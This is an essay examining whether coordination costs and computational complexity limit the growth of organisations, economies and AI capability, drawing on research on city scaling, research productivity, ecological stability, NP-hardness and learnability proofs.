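In *Human Civilization II*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam argues that an organisation under hierarchical control cannot, as a whole, behave in a more complex way than the person controlling it. Complexity here means roughly how much information it takes to describe the behaviour. An army marching in step has thousands of members, but a few words can describe what it does. If one person has to provide all the coordination between departments, the departments' joint behaviour can't be more varied than the instructions that person can give. Bar-Yam thinks this is why human organisations have been moving away from hierarchical control as the world has become more complex.

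The claim is hard to dispute for an organisation in which all coordination passes through one person, but few organisations are like that. Simon pointed out that the formal hierarchy exists only on paper, and that people in real organisations deal with one another in many other ways.

A manager can also choose between plans they could not have written. Choosing between two aircraft designs takes a single yes-or-no decision, but each design may fill thousands of pages. Bar-Yam could reply that his claim is about behaviour at the scale of the whole organisation, and that most of those pages describe details inside the parts. But the wings and fuselage have to fit together, and engineers make them fit by talking to one another or following a shared specification, which the chief executive may never hear about.

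C4SS's *Complexity As a Fundamental Diseconomy of Scale*, an essay from an anarchist think tank, uses a similar argument about bottlenecks to predict that networks of independent workers will outperform large hierarchies. A small group at the centre has to simplify what it hears, so it misses things. The essay attributes the success of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, to the freedom it gave researchers. This fits the argument, but it also shows that a very large company can avoid the bottleneck in at least part of its work without breaking up.

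Even if Bar-Yam is right, his argument shows a limit on only one way of organising, not on size itself. He believes that civilisation has already become more complex than any individual.

### Planning for agents who see different things

Even two agents can be very hard to coordinate if each sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman studied problems such as two robots pushing a box in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000). At every step, each robot gets a reading from its own sensors and chooses an action. The two actions together affect what happens next and the pair's reward. A planner has to give each robot, in advance, a rule for what to do after every possible sequence of readings.

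Suppose each robot has two possible readings and two possible actions at each of five steps. A robot could see 62 different sequences of readings, so there are 2^62 possible rules for each robot and 2^124 pairs of rules, about 2 followed by 37 zeros. Each extra step roughly squares the number of pairs.

A single robot with poor sensors also has 2^62 rules to choose from, but its planner doesn't have to compare them all. The planner can calculate how likely each state of the world is after a given sequence of readings, then find the best action for that sequence, working backwards from the last step. This fails with two robots because the best action for one depends on what the other will do, and the first robot doesn't have the other's readings. The planner therefore has to choose all the rules together.

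Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem of finding the best plan for two or more agents is NEXP-complete. NEXP resembles NP, except that checking a solution may take exponential instead of polynomial time. Their proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles that must match their neighbours. Each agent is shown one position on the grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They can be sure to avoid a penalty only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid, so finding the best plan means solving the puzzle.

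Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method solves every NEXP-complete problem, whereas the same claim about NP-complete problems depends on the unproved belief that P and NP differ. They expect the worst cases of NEXP-complete problems to take doubly exponential time, something like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

The theorem, though, is about finding optimal plans in the worst case. In 2003 Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues extended the hardness result to plans that are guaranteed to be nearly optimal, so a planner cannot avoid it just by accepting a small shortfall. But a plan can work well without any guarantee, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs by following a few simple rules and calling out to each other.

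Planning becomes easier if the agents can share all their readings at every step without using time or resources, because they can then act as a single agent. The same was true in Tsitsiklis and Athans's problem. The difficulty comes from agents having different information, and it is already fully present with two agents. The theorem therefore does not show that coordination becomes drastically harder as a team grows from 10 members to 1,000.

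### Which structures are cheap?

How fast coordination costs grow depends on who has to communicate with whom. The table gives the number of links or messages for several structures, with 1,000 agents as an example.

| Structure | Growth | With 1,000 agents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports to one hub | linear, n − 1 | about 1,000 | a hub that can handle every message |
| Tree with summaries | linear, n − 1 | about 1,000 | summaries that keep what matters |
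| Small groups joined in levels | linear, g(n − 1)/2 | about 5,000, in groups of ten | weak ties between groups |
| Tree that passes up every report in full | near-linear, n log n | about 3,000, with ten subordinates each | a top level that can read everything |
| Every pair talks | quadratic, n(n − 1)/2 | about 500,000 | time for n − 1 conversations each |
| Every possible subgroup meets | exponential, about 2ⁿ | a number 302 digits long | more time than anyone has |

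At this size, the near-linear structure requires less coordination than the small groups because its constant factor is smaller. With ten subordinates per manager, it would require more only above about 100,000 agents.

Counting links can overstate or understate how much work coordination takes. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that n(n − 1)/2 is the number of links that agents could use, and they may never use most of them. A structure with few links can still require a lot of work if each message is long or hard to produce. In their tests, a team of AI agents organised around a hub made a third fewer calls than a rival system but processed about four times as much text.

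The nature of the work limits which structure a team can use. Brooks gave reaping wheat as an example of work that people can divide without talking to one another, so a thousand reapers should harvest nearly a hundred times as much as ten. Writing an operating system is much harder to divide, and a team that still adopts the structure with the least communication will make mistakes that more conversation would have prevented.

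## Have economies hit limits as they grew?

If coordination costs always outgrew the benefits of size, people in big cities would produce less on average than people in small ones, and technical progress would have slowed as the world's population rose. Enough records exist to check both predictions.

### What happens when a city doubles

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, gathered figures for hundreds of cities in the United States, China and Europe and fitted them to the formula

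Y = Y₀ × N^β.

N is a city's population, Y is the total amount of something in the city, such as wages or road surface, and Y₀ is a constant. If β is 1, the amount per person is the same in cities of every size. If β is above 1, bigger cities have more per person, and if it is below 1, they have less.

| | β | A city twice the size has | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many | 21% more |
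| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 2.23 times as many | 12% more |
| Economic output, China | 1.15 | 2.22 times as much | 11% more |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | twice as much | the same |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much | 11% less |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 1.71 times as many | 15% less |

An exponent of 1.15 means a gain per person of about 11 per cent with each doubling of population (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11), not the 15 per cent sometimes inferred, as in *Universities Scale Like Cities*. Between a city of one million and a city of ten million, the gain per person is 41 per cent.

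Bettencourt and colleagues explain the low exponents by shared infrastructure and the high ones by social contact. More pairs of people make a large group harder to coordinate, but they also create more chances to trade, learn and steal. If output rose in proportion to the number of pairs, β would be close to 2. It is much closer to 1, presumably because a resident of Shanghai deals with only a tiny share of the other residents.

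These figures compare different cities at about the same time, not one city as it grows. Productive cities attract people, so size may be partly a result of high output. The exponents also depend on where each city's boundary is drawn. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) built more than 20,000 maps of the cities of England and Wales. They varied how densely populated an area had to be, and how many of its residents had to commute to a city, to count as part of that city. Total income rose roughly in proportion to population on all of these maps. For patents, β was above 1 when they counted every town of more than 10,000 people, but they could not rule out a β of 1 when they counted only those above 50,000. Cambridge produced far more patents than its size would suggest, while some much larger places produced none in ten years.

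*The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls this dependence on borders a serious problem, because it can change whether an exponent is above or below 1. The extra 11 per cent is therefore uncertain. But even the sceptical results show income per person holding steady as cities get bigger, whereas it would fall if coordination became cripplingly difficult.

Bettencourt and colleagues also derive a different kind of limit by supposing that a city spends its output on supporting its residents and adding new ones. If β is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, until it covers only the upkeep of existing residents and growth stops. If β is above 1, growth speeds up, and in the formula the population becomes infinite on a definite date. Resources would run out before then, so the city has to keep finding major innovations that restart the process, with less time to find each one.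 By their rough estimate, a city of a million has about 50 years, which works out to 35 years for a city of ten million. The calculation assumes that cities turn extra output into extra people, which rich cities mostly don't do.

### More people, more inventors

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found a similar acceleration in the population of the whole world. The model rests on two assumptions:

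1. Each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.
2. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer people. Population therefore grew in step with technology.

Together they imply that the growth *rate* of population is proportional to its size, so population grows much faster than exponentially. Kremer's figures fit this pattern until the late twentieth century, although the early ones are rough guesses.

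| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 233,000 years |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 2,100 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. After the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. By 1500 the regions that had started with more people had more advanced technology and denser populations. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of population from differences in climate, crops and animals.

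Nothing in this record suggests that a larger population made progress harder overall, but it also shows the risk of extending curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over eight billion. Growth had slowed because people generally have fewer children as they become richer, which Kremer's fuller model allows for. This slowdown is a limit of a sort, but it has nothing to do with coordination or calculation.

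### Eighteen times the researchers

Kremer's simple model assumes that a given number of people can keep technology improving at a constant percentage rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this assumption by dividing the growth rate in a field by the research effort behind it. They usually measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of a college graduate, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For diseases, they counted scientific publications and compared them with years of life saved.

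| | Period | Effort multiplied by | Results per unit of effort divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Cancer (all publications) | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

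The first row covers Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace hardly changed over the period, but keeping it up took 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start. That figure ranges from 8 to 26, depending on whose research one counts as relevant. Results per unit of effort have not always fallen. They rose for cotton if the count includes research on pests and weeds, and for cancer until the mid-1980s, after which they fell.

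Output can keep growing exponentially under these conditions if effort does too. Let A be the level of technology, S the research effort and d a measure of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues use the formula

growth rate of A = a × S / A^d,

where a is a constant. If d is 1, doubling A halves the growth that each researcher produces. To keep A growing steadily, S has to rise as fast as A^d, so the growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of effort divided by d. American research effort has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. With d at 3, roughly their estimate for the whole economy, that supports growth of about 1.4 per cent a year in productivity, which is close to what happened.

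The formula also shows what happens if research effort stops growing. Suppose productivity is rising by 1.5 per cent a year and the number of researchers then stays fixed. After a century, productivity has risen by 77 per cent instead of about 350 per cent. Growth has slowed to less than 0.3 per cent a year by then, though it never stops. For chips, d is only about 0.2, so ideas become harder to find much more slowly as chips improve. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the formula implies that the number of transistors on a chip would still have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three millionfold. Research on chips became so much less productive because chips improved so much, not because each improvement made the next one unusually hard to find.

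Two recent studies dispute the explanation. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and finds that an extra dollar of research raised a firm's productivity more than it used to. It concludes that new products and methods must be going out of date faster. If a firm's invention mainly replaces a rival's, the firm can gain a lot while the economy gains little. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms now get more patents per unit of research, and that patents are about as strongly associated with productivity growth as before. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined.

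Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Fort and colleagues count patents, which can cover large or small advances. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. The newer studies do not contradict them on that narrower question, since the economy does far more research than it used to but does not grow any faster.

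### When does complexity stop paying?

Diminishing returns can in principle turn negative. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that this destroyed several ancient states. In his account, societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and public works, all of which their people must support. They use the cheapest solutions first, so each further addition costs more and achieves less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has nothing left for emergencies. Some of its members would then be better off without it, and a bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have survived brings it down.

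Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. Early conquests paid for themselves with plunder. Once expansion stopped, the empire had to pay for its army and administration out of yearly taxes on farming. Emperors covered shortfalls by putting less silver in the coins, which were almost pure under Augustus and less than 5 per cent silver by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to fund both, and some peasants abandoned their land. Tainter gave similar accounts of the Classic Maya and of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. He also pointed to falling returns from modern research and medicine, as Bloom and colleagues later did in more detail.

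The historical part of the theory is hard to test because nobody has a measure of what a layer of Roman administration was worth. Without one, there is a risk of inferring low returns from the collapse they are supposed to explain. Other historians put more weight on invasions and on the loss of North Africa, whose taxes helped to pay the army. Jared Diamond objected that Tainter was too quick to assume that complex societies would manage their natural resources well. The eastern half of the empire had much the same kind of government but lasted until 1453. Tainter later argued that it survived by becoming simpler in the seventh century, which fits the theory but also means that a society can become simpler without disappearing.

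C4SS extends the argument to dominant companies, which it expects to stagnate because a reorganisation would threaten the people at the top. This might plausibly explain why an organisation keeps adding layers after they stop being useful. But other companies can grow in place of the stagnant ones, as with Williamson's firms.

### Would a large economy be stable?

A different argument for a limit comes from ecology. In 1972 Robert May asked whether an ecosystem with more species is more stable, as most ecologists then believed. The model has n species, each of which would return to its normal numbers if left alone after a disturbance. Any species affects any other with probability C. The effects are random, as likely to be positive as negative, with a typical strength s measured against the speed of recovery. For large n, the system is almost certain to be unstable, so that small disturbances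 grow, if

s × √(nC) > 1.

With s and C both at 0.1, the threshold is 1,000 species. At 500 species the left-hand side is 0.71 and disturbances die out, while at 2,000 it is 1.41 and they grow.

The result contains a square root because it assumes random interactions, whose positive and negative effects partly cancel. This assumption also excludes helpful structure, such as weak ties between groups or links that counteract one another. The result therefore describes nearly all systems assembled by drawing links at random, but real ecosystems and economies grew gradually, and unstable arrangements tended to collapse along the way. Even in the random case, a system can grow without becoming unstable. If each species interacts with about 50 others however many species there are, nC stays at 50 and the system remains stable at any size.

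*Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) replies that later studies found the same instability in networks with realistic clusters and hubs, and in models that allow for large disturbances. It accepts that large systems can evolve but predicts that they will have frequent large fluctuations.

Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, built an economic version. Each firm buys from c suppliers and cannot replace one input with another. To make z units of its product, it needs J units from each supplier. In the simplest case, the economy can function only if

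z > J × c,

because otherwise firms would use up everything they make. Suppose z is 10 and J is 1. With eight suppliers per firm, the economy has to produce five units in total for every unit that reaches a household, since the suppliers also have suppliers. If the firms' requirements rise to 9.9 units, it has to produce 100. An economy that close to the threshold is fragile, because a small loss of productivity at one firm can spread through long chains of suppliers.

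Randomness matters less here than in May's model. Firms need every input, so their requirements add up instead of cancelling, and the threshold depends on c rather than its square root. The random links and differences between firms mainly affect how far a crisis spreads. Nearly all firms fail together if they are similar, but a shock can cause a crisis of almost any size if their productivity varies a lot.

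Moran and Bouchaud argue that economies drift towards the threshold as products need more kinds of input, firms drop spare suppliers to save money and owners demand higher profits. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, a shortage of a few minor components disrupted car production. They also conclude that "a growing economy can only become more unstable with time", because adding a firm has the same effect as making the existing firms less productive.

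That conclusion depends on how the new firm joins. In Moran and Bouchaud's equations, the extra burden on an existing firm is proportional to what it buys from the newcomer, so a new bakery that sells only to households adds none. When existing firms do buy from the newcomer, the model adds the purchase to everything they already needed and leaves their productivity unchanged. A real manufacturer usually buys a new machine tool because it saves more than it costs. Moran and Bouchaud say that the economy stays stable if productivity rises fast enough, so stability in their model depends on whether productivity keeps up with complexity, and there is no fixed maximum size. The economy also becomes stable if firms can substitute inputs easily enough. The model leaves out the search for new suppliers.

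The available evidence suggests that larger national economies are slightly steadier than smaller ones. In 1998 David Canning and colleagues found that growth rates fluctuated about 30 per cent less in an economy ten times larger. If the parts of an economy were independent of one another, the fluctuations would have been almost 70 per cent smaller. So shocks do seem to spread between the parts, but not enough to make larger economies less steady.

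### More parts, more ways to fail

In *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021) suggest why growth might become harder even if good ideas are plentiful. Inventors can combine existing ideas in an enormous number of ways, but a product with more parts has more places where something can go wrong. In their model, the quality of each step is a random number between 0 and 1, and the product is only as good as its worst step. With M steps, the quality of the worst one averages 1/(M + 1), which is 0.1 for nine steps and 0.01 for 99.

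A watchmaker who has to get each of N parts right and fit every part to every other faces N + N(N − 1)/2 possible points of failure, or 5,050 for 100 parts. If the watchmaker instead builds 20 modules of five parts each, fits the parts together within each module, and then fits the modules to one another, the 100 parts, 200 pairs of parts within modules and 190 pairs of modules make 490 points of failure. With the best module size, the number grows roughly as N^(4/3) instead of N², so a thousand parts have about 10,000 points of failure instead of 500,000.

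Adding parts is worthwhile if it raises the quality of a perfect product faster than it adds points of failure. For a watch with N parts, the quality of a perfect watch has to grow faster than N² without modules, but only faster than N^(4/3) with them. If the modules fit together without adjustment, it only has to grow faster than N.

Designers can sometimes remove parts. Benzell and Brynjolfsson compare the patent for a 600-horsepower propeller engine, which labels 196 parts, with Frank Whittle's 1940 patent for a 2,187-horsepower jet engine, which labels about 50. Firms can also buy standard components without learning how to make them.

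The model is harsher than real manufacturing because nobody in it can test parts and replace the faulty ones. Its mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the model is thin. It predicts a widening gap between the largest firms and typical ones. Benzell and Brynjolfsson find a widening gap in three of the four American sectors they examine, but many other things could explain it.

### Did growth stop or become more expensive?

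Some ancient states did collapse, and complexity may have been part of the reason. Modern economies have not yet reached a size at which further growth makes people poorer. Measured growth in American productivity has fallen by less than half since the 1930s, while the research effort behind it has risen 23-fold, so on this measure the same growth now takes much more research.

How long growth can continue at the same pace depends on how long research effort can keep rising. American research effort has grown several times faster than the population, partly because a larger share of people's work has gone into research, and that share cannot rise forever. If the share levelled off and the population grew by 1 per cent a year, then with d at 3 productivity would eventually grow by only about a third of a per cent a year, unless something other than people did more of the research.

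## Do theorems about hard problems limit how capable AI can become?

AI could do more of that research, unless it gets stuck on the same hard problems as people do. Ramez Naam expected it to get stuck. His main evidence was that simulating molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and crudest methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a similar argument about mathematics. He wrote that theorists have proved that some problems will always be hard for computers, so for now the people who can make progress on them "need never fear for lack of work".

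Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who rejects the argument, fills in its missing steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve, such as planning, proving theorems and playing Go, are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve more than small instances of such tasks.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than its rivals do.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
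5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So even an AI that is better than everyone else changes little, and all AIs together change little too.

The third step follows if the work doubles with each unit of size, because even a million times the computing power adds only about 20 units. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks each of the first five steps is doubtful or false.

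### How often do the hardest cases come up?

A proof of NP-hardness is about methods that must find the exact answer to every instance. Few agents need such a method. Branwen gives several ways of avoiding the difficulty, and each of them fails in some circumstances:

| Way round | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a near-best answer | a delivery route 1% too long | a password with one wrong character is useless |
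| Rely on typical cases | most timetables and routes | someone has picked the instance to be hard |
| Use special structure | sorting exam papers into 101 piles, one for each mark from 0 to 100 | the data have no such structure |
| Accept a tiny risk of error | random tests for prime numbers | nobody knows a fast random method either |
| Change the problem | painting lines on a warehouse floor for robots to follow | the agent does not control its surroundings |

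Typical planning problems can be much easier than the worst cases. A computer can turn a planning task into a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables, then look for values that make the formula true. Finding such values is called satisfiability, or SAT, and is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. In 2012 Jussi Rintanen reported a planner that solved a satellite-scheduling test this way. The formula had nearly 20 million variables, so the number of possible combinations has about six million digits. The planner found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice. A random formula with a thousand variables can be much harder to solve than this large but repetitive one.

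The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

Random methods help less than the rest of the list. If a test for primes wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, 20 independent runs reduce the chance of a mistake to about one in a trillion. But most theorists believe randomness never turns an exponential task into a polynomial one. Branwen ranks changing the problem near the top in practical importance. Driverless cars, for instance, can carry laser sensors that measure distance directly, so they do not have to see as well as a human driver.

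### Faster machines and better algorithms

Branwen also argues that better code, better chips or more chips can undermine the third step, because an agent has more than a slight lead if it can handle inputs two or ten times larger than its rivals can.

Adding hardware works when the computation required grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but when it grows exponentially, the extra power increases the size we can solve by only a few units. More hardware is therefore a good answer only for tasks that are already manageable because an approximate solution is enough, the problem has structure we can exploit, or the particular case happens to be easy.

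Better algorithms can change the growth rate itself, and AI has begun to find them. Until October 2026 most theorists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every method for a basic form of SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI then announced an algorithm that grows more slowly than that, with an exponent proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n).

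For a million variables, this expression is about 0.97n, using logarithms to base 2, so the algorithm saves little over trying every combination unless the constant in front is also small. Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use. It also gives nothing new for the travelling salesperson problem, because translating that problem into SAT adds too many variables. The result does show that nearly all the experts can be wrong about which row of the table a problem belongs in.

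### When a rough answer is hard too

Branwen's case relies heavily on approximation, where complexity theory has become less encouraging since he wrote. Imagine thousands of clocks, each with p hours on its face, and a pile of notes such as "clock A is three hours ahead of clock B". If all the notes are consistent, setting the clocks is easy, because you can set one and follow the notes to the others. But if the best possible setting satisfies only 99 per cent of the notes, the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, states that finding a setting that satisfies even 1 per cent is NP-hard when p is large enough.

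OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture in October 2026. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz writes, in a summary included in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, that the proof settles how closely fast methods can approximate many optimisation problems. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Guaranteeing any higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard.

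Some problems are hard even to solve approximately. For example, it is NP-hard to guarantee finding a group of mutual friends on a social network that is even a thousandth the size of the largest such group. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes another case, the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location. In many dimensions, it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance is within a certain multiple of the smallest possible, and that multiple grows as a power of the number of dimensions.

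These theorems weaken the claim that one can always settle for a good approximation, but not the reply about typical cases, because they too are about the hardest instances. A method guaranteed to reach 87.8 per cent of the optimum may reach 99 per cent on the networks people actually want to split.

### A small advantage over many games

Even if an AI were only slightly better at each task, the fourth and fifth steps could still fail. Branwen's example is chess. In 2016 the best program, Komodo, had a rating of about 3358, and the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, was about 2882. In the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score per game is

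1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94,

where 476 is the difference between the ratings. Branwen takes this to mean that Komodo would win 94 per cent of games, and works out that it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The arithmetic is right if every game has a winner, since the chance of winning at least three games out of five is then 0.998.

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so 0.94 could also mean 88 wins and 12 draws in every 100 games. Komodo would then fail to win a match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches instead of once in 500. Allowing for draws therefore strengthens the example. The rating gap is less certain, because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs.

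An advantage of 94 to 6 is large, though. How far a small edge grows depends on how often the contest repeats and whether the winner takes everything. A player who wins 55 per cent of games wins only 59 per cent of five-game matches, but about 84 per cent of 101-game matches. An investor who earns 6 per cent a year instead of 5 has about 60 per cent more after 50 years, which is a lot but not enough to take over the market.

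Branwen also compares animal brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat does not seem eleven times cleverer than a mouse, so each extra neuron apparently adds less than the one before. Yet the difference between cats and humans was enough for humans to reshape the planet. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, so neuron count alone does not explain that difference, and nobody has a scale for measuring the diminishing returns. The comparison still shows that returns can diminish by one measure while the consequences are enormous.

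### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Developers mostly build AI by training it on examples. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal proof that no method of this kind can produce human-like behaviour in a feasible amount of time.

An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person did in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s. In the problem that van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

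Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The first term on the right is the probability for random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and n is 1,000 and the margin is 1/n, then a program that is right 50.1 per cent of the time is good enough. Dr Ingenia is also allowed to fail on most attempts. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

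The proof compares this task with one called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone shows you strings of n bits, each with a single extra bit attached, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program can predict the extra bit every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. The argument then runs as follows:

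1. Suppose that someone has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the extra bits as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh data. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, there is none.
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast solution. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

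Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, which a machine could in principle reproduce. But they conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They think building the mind's abilities one at a time would not help, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would also be a fast way to build the whole.

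### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong at the second step. The fast method was supposed to learn human behaviour, and nothing guarantees that it also works on strings and bits unrelated to humans. The proof needs a method that can learn from any data a computer could efficiently generate, which is a far stronger requirement. Researchers have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can learn every pattern of that kind.

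The same proof would show that much easier tasks are impossible. The mathematics is the same for "the right label for a photograph" as for "human-like behaviour", yet in 2012 a neural network learned to label photographs in the large ImageNet collection with good accuracy. Guerzhoy's simplest example is telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. The proof would apply to that task too, even though a program can learn it from a few examples.

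Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, and people writing English put words in certain orders. Learning methods have built-in biases that may suit one kind of data and not another. The network that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which makes sense because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that no such bias suits it.

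One possible repair relies on people's ability to follow complicated procedures. Someone with a secret codebook can encrypt messages by hand, and no program could learn to predict the result without the codebook. But another person couldn't either, so this is a poor test of whether an AI is human-like. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour *is* learnable.

The rebuttal appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the original proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds a further objection, based on evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do so in a feasible time, then either P = NP or humans exist by almost unbelievable luck. This counts against the view that human-level intelligence is infeasible by every route. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues,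 because their theorem is about learning from recorded behaviour, and evolution did not work that way.

They do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy's main objection. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest still cited their proof as showing that AI systems are decoys, in an article warning psychologists against using AI as a substitute for people. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* quotes van Rooij as saying that "we can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code". That may be good advice for psychologists, but it does not depend on the theorem.

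Even a sound version of the theorem would limit how well AI can imitate people more than how capable it can become. The first version of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned to predict the moves of human experts and did so correctly about 55 per cent of the time. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, predicted them correctly only about 51 per cent of the time but played far better.

### Proteins, Go and the Riemann hypothesis

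Three areas once served as examples of what hard problems would keep out of reach.

Naam pointed out that some forms of protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on its shape, are exponentially difficult. In simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard. Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and the company has since released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

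The hardness result still holds, but it covers every possible chain, while living things use chains that fold reliably, often in less than a second. If folding a chain required solving a hard search problem, the chain would get stuck, and natural selection would remove it. This resembles Jain's remark about laptops and markets, since a computer should be able to find any shape that a protein reaches quickly. AlphaFold also learned from a large library of known shapes, and it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives.

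For Go on boards of any size, working out who wins with perfect play is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. But that result describes how difficulty grows with the board, so it implies nothing about the fixed 19-by-19 board people play on. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Winning did not require knowing perfect play, which nobody has worked out for the full board. As Aaronson has put it, robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better imperfect rules of thumb than ours.

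This also answers a recent form of the complexity argument. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real decisions depend on so many interacting factors that no physical computer could calculate the value of every outcome. A shopper who weighs 24 features of a product, each on a ten-point scale, faces 10^24 combinations. Heylighen concludes that the AI people fear, which ruthlessly maximises a fixed goal, could not exist. The calculation rules out a perfect maximiser. But shoppers choose products without evaluating every combination, and a program could pursue a fixed goal by rules of thumb, as Go programs do.

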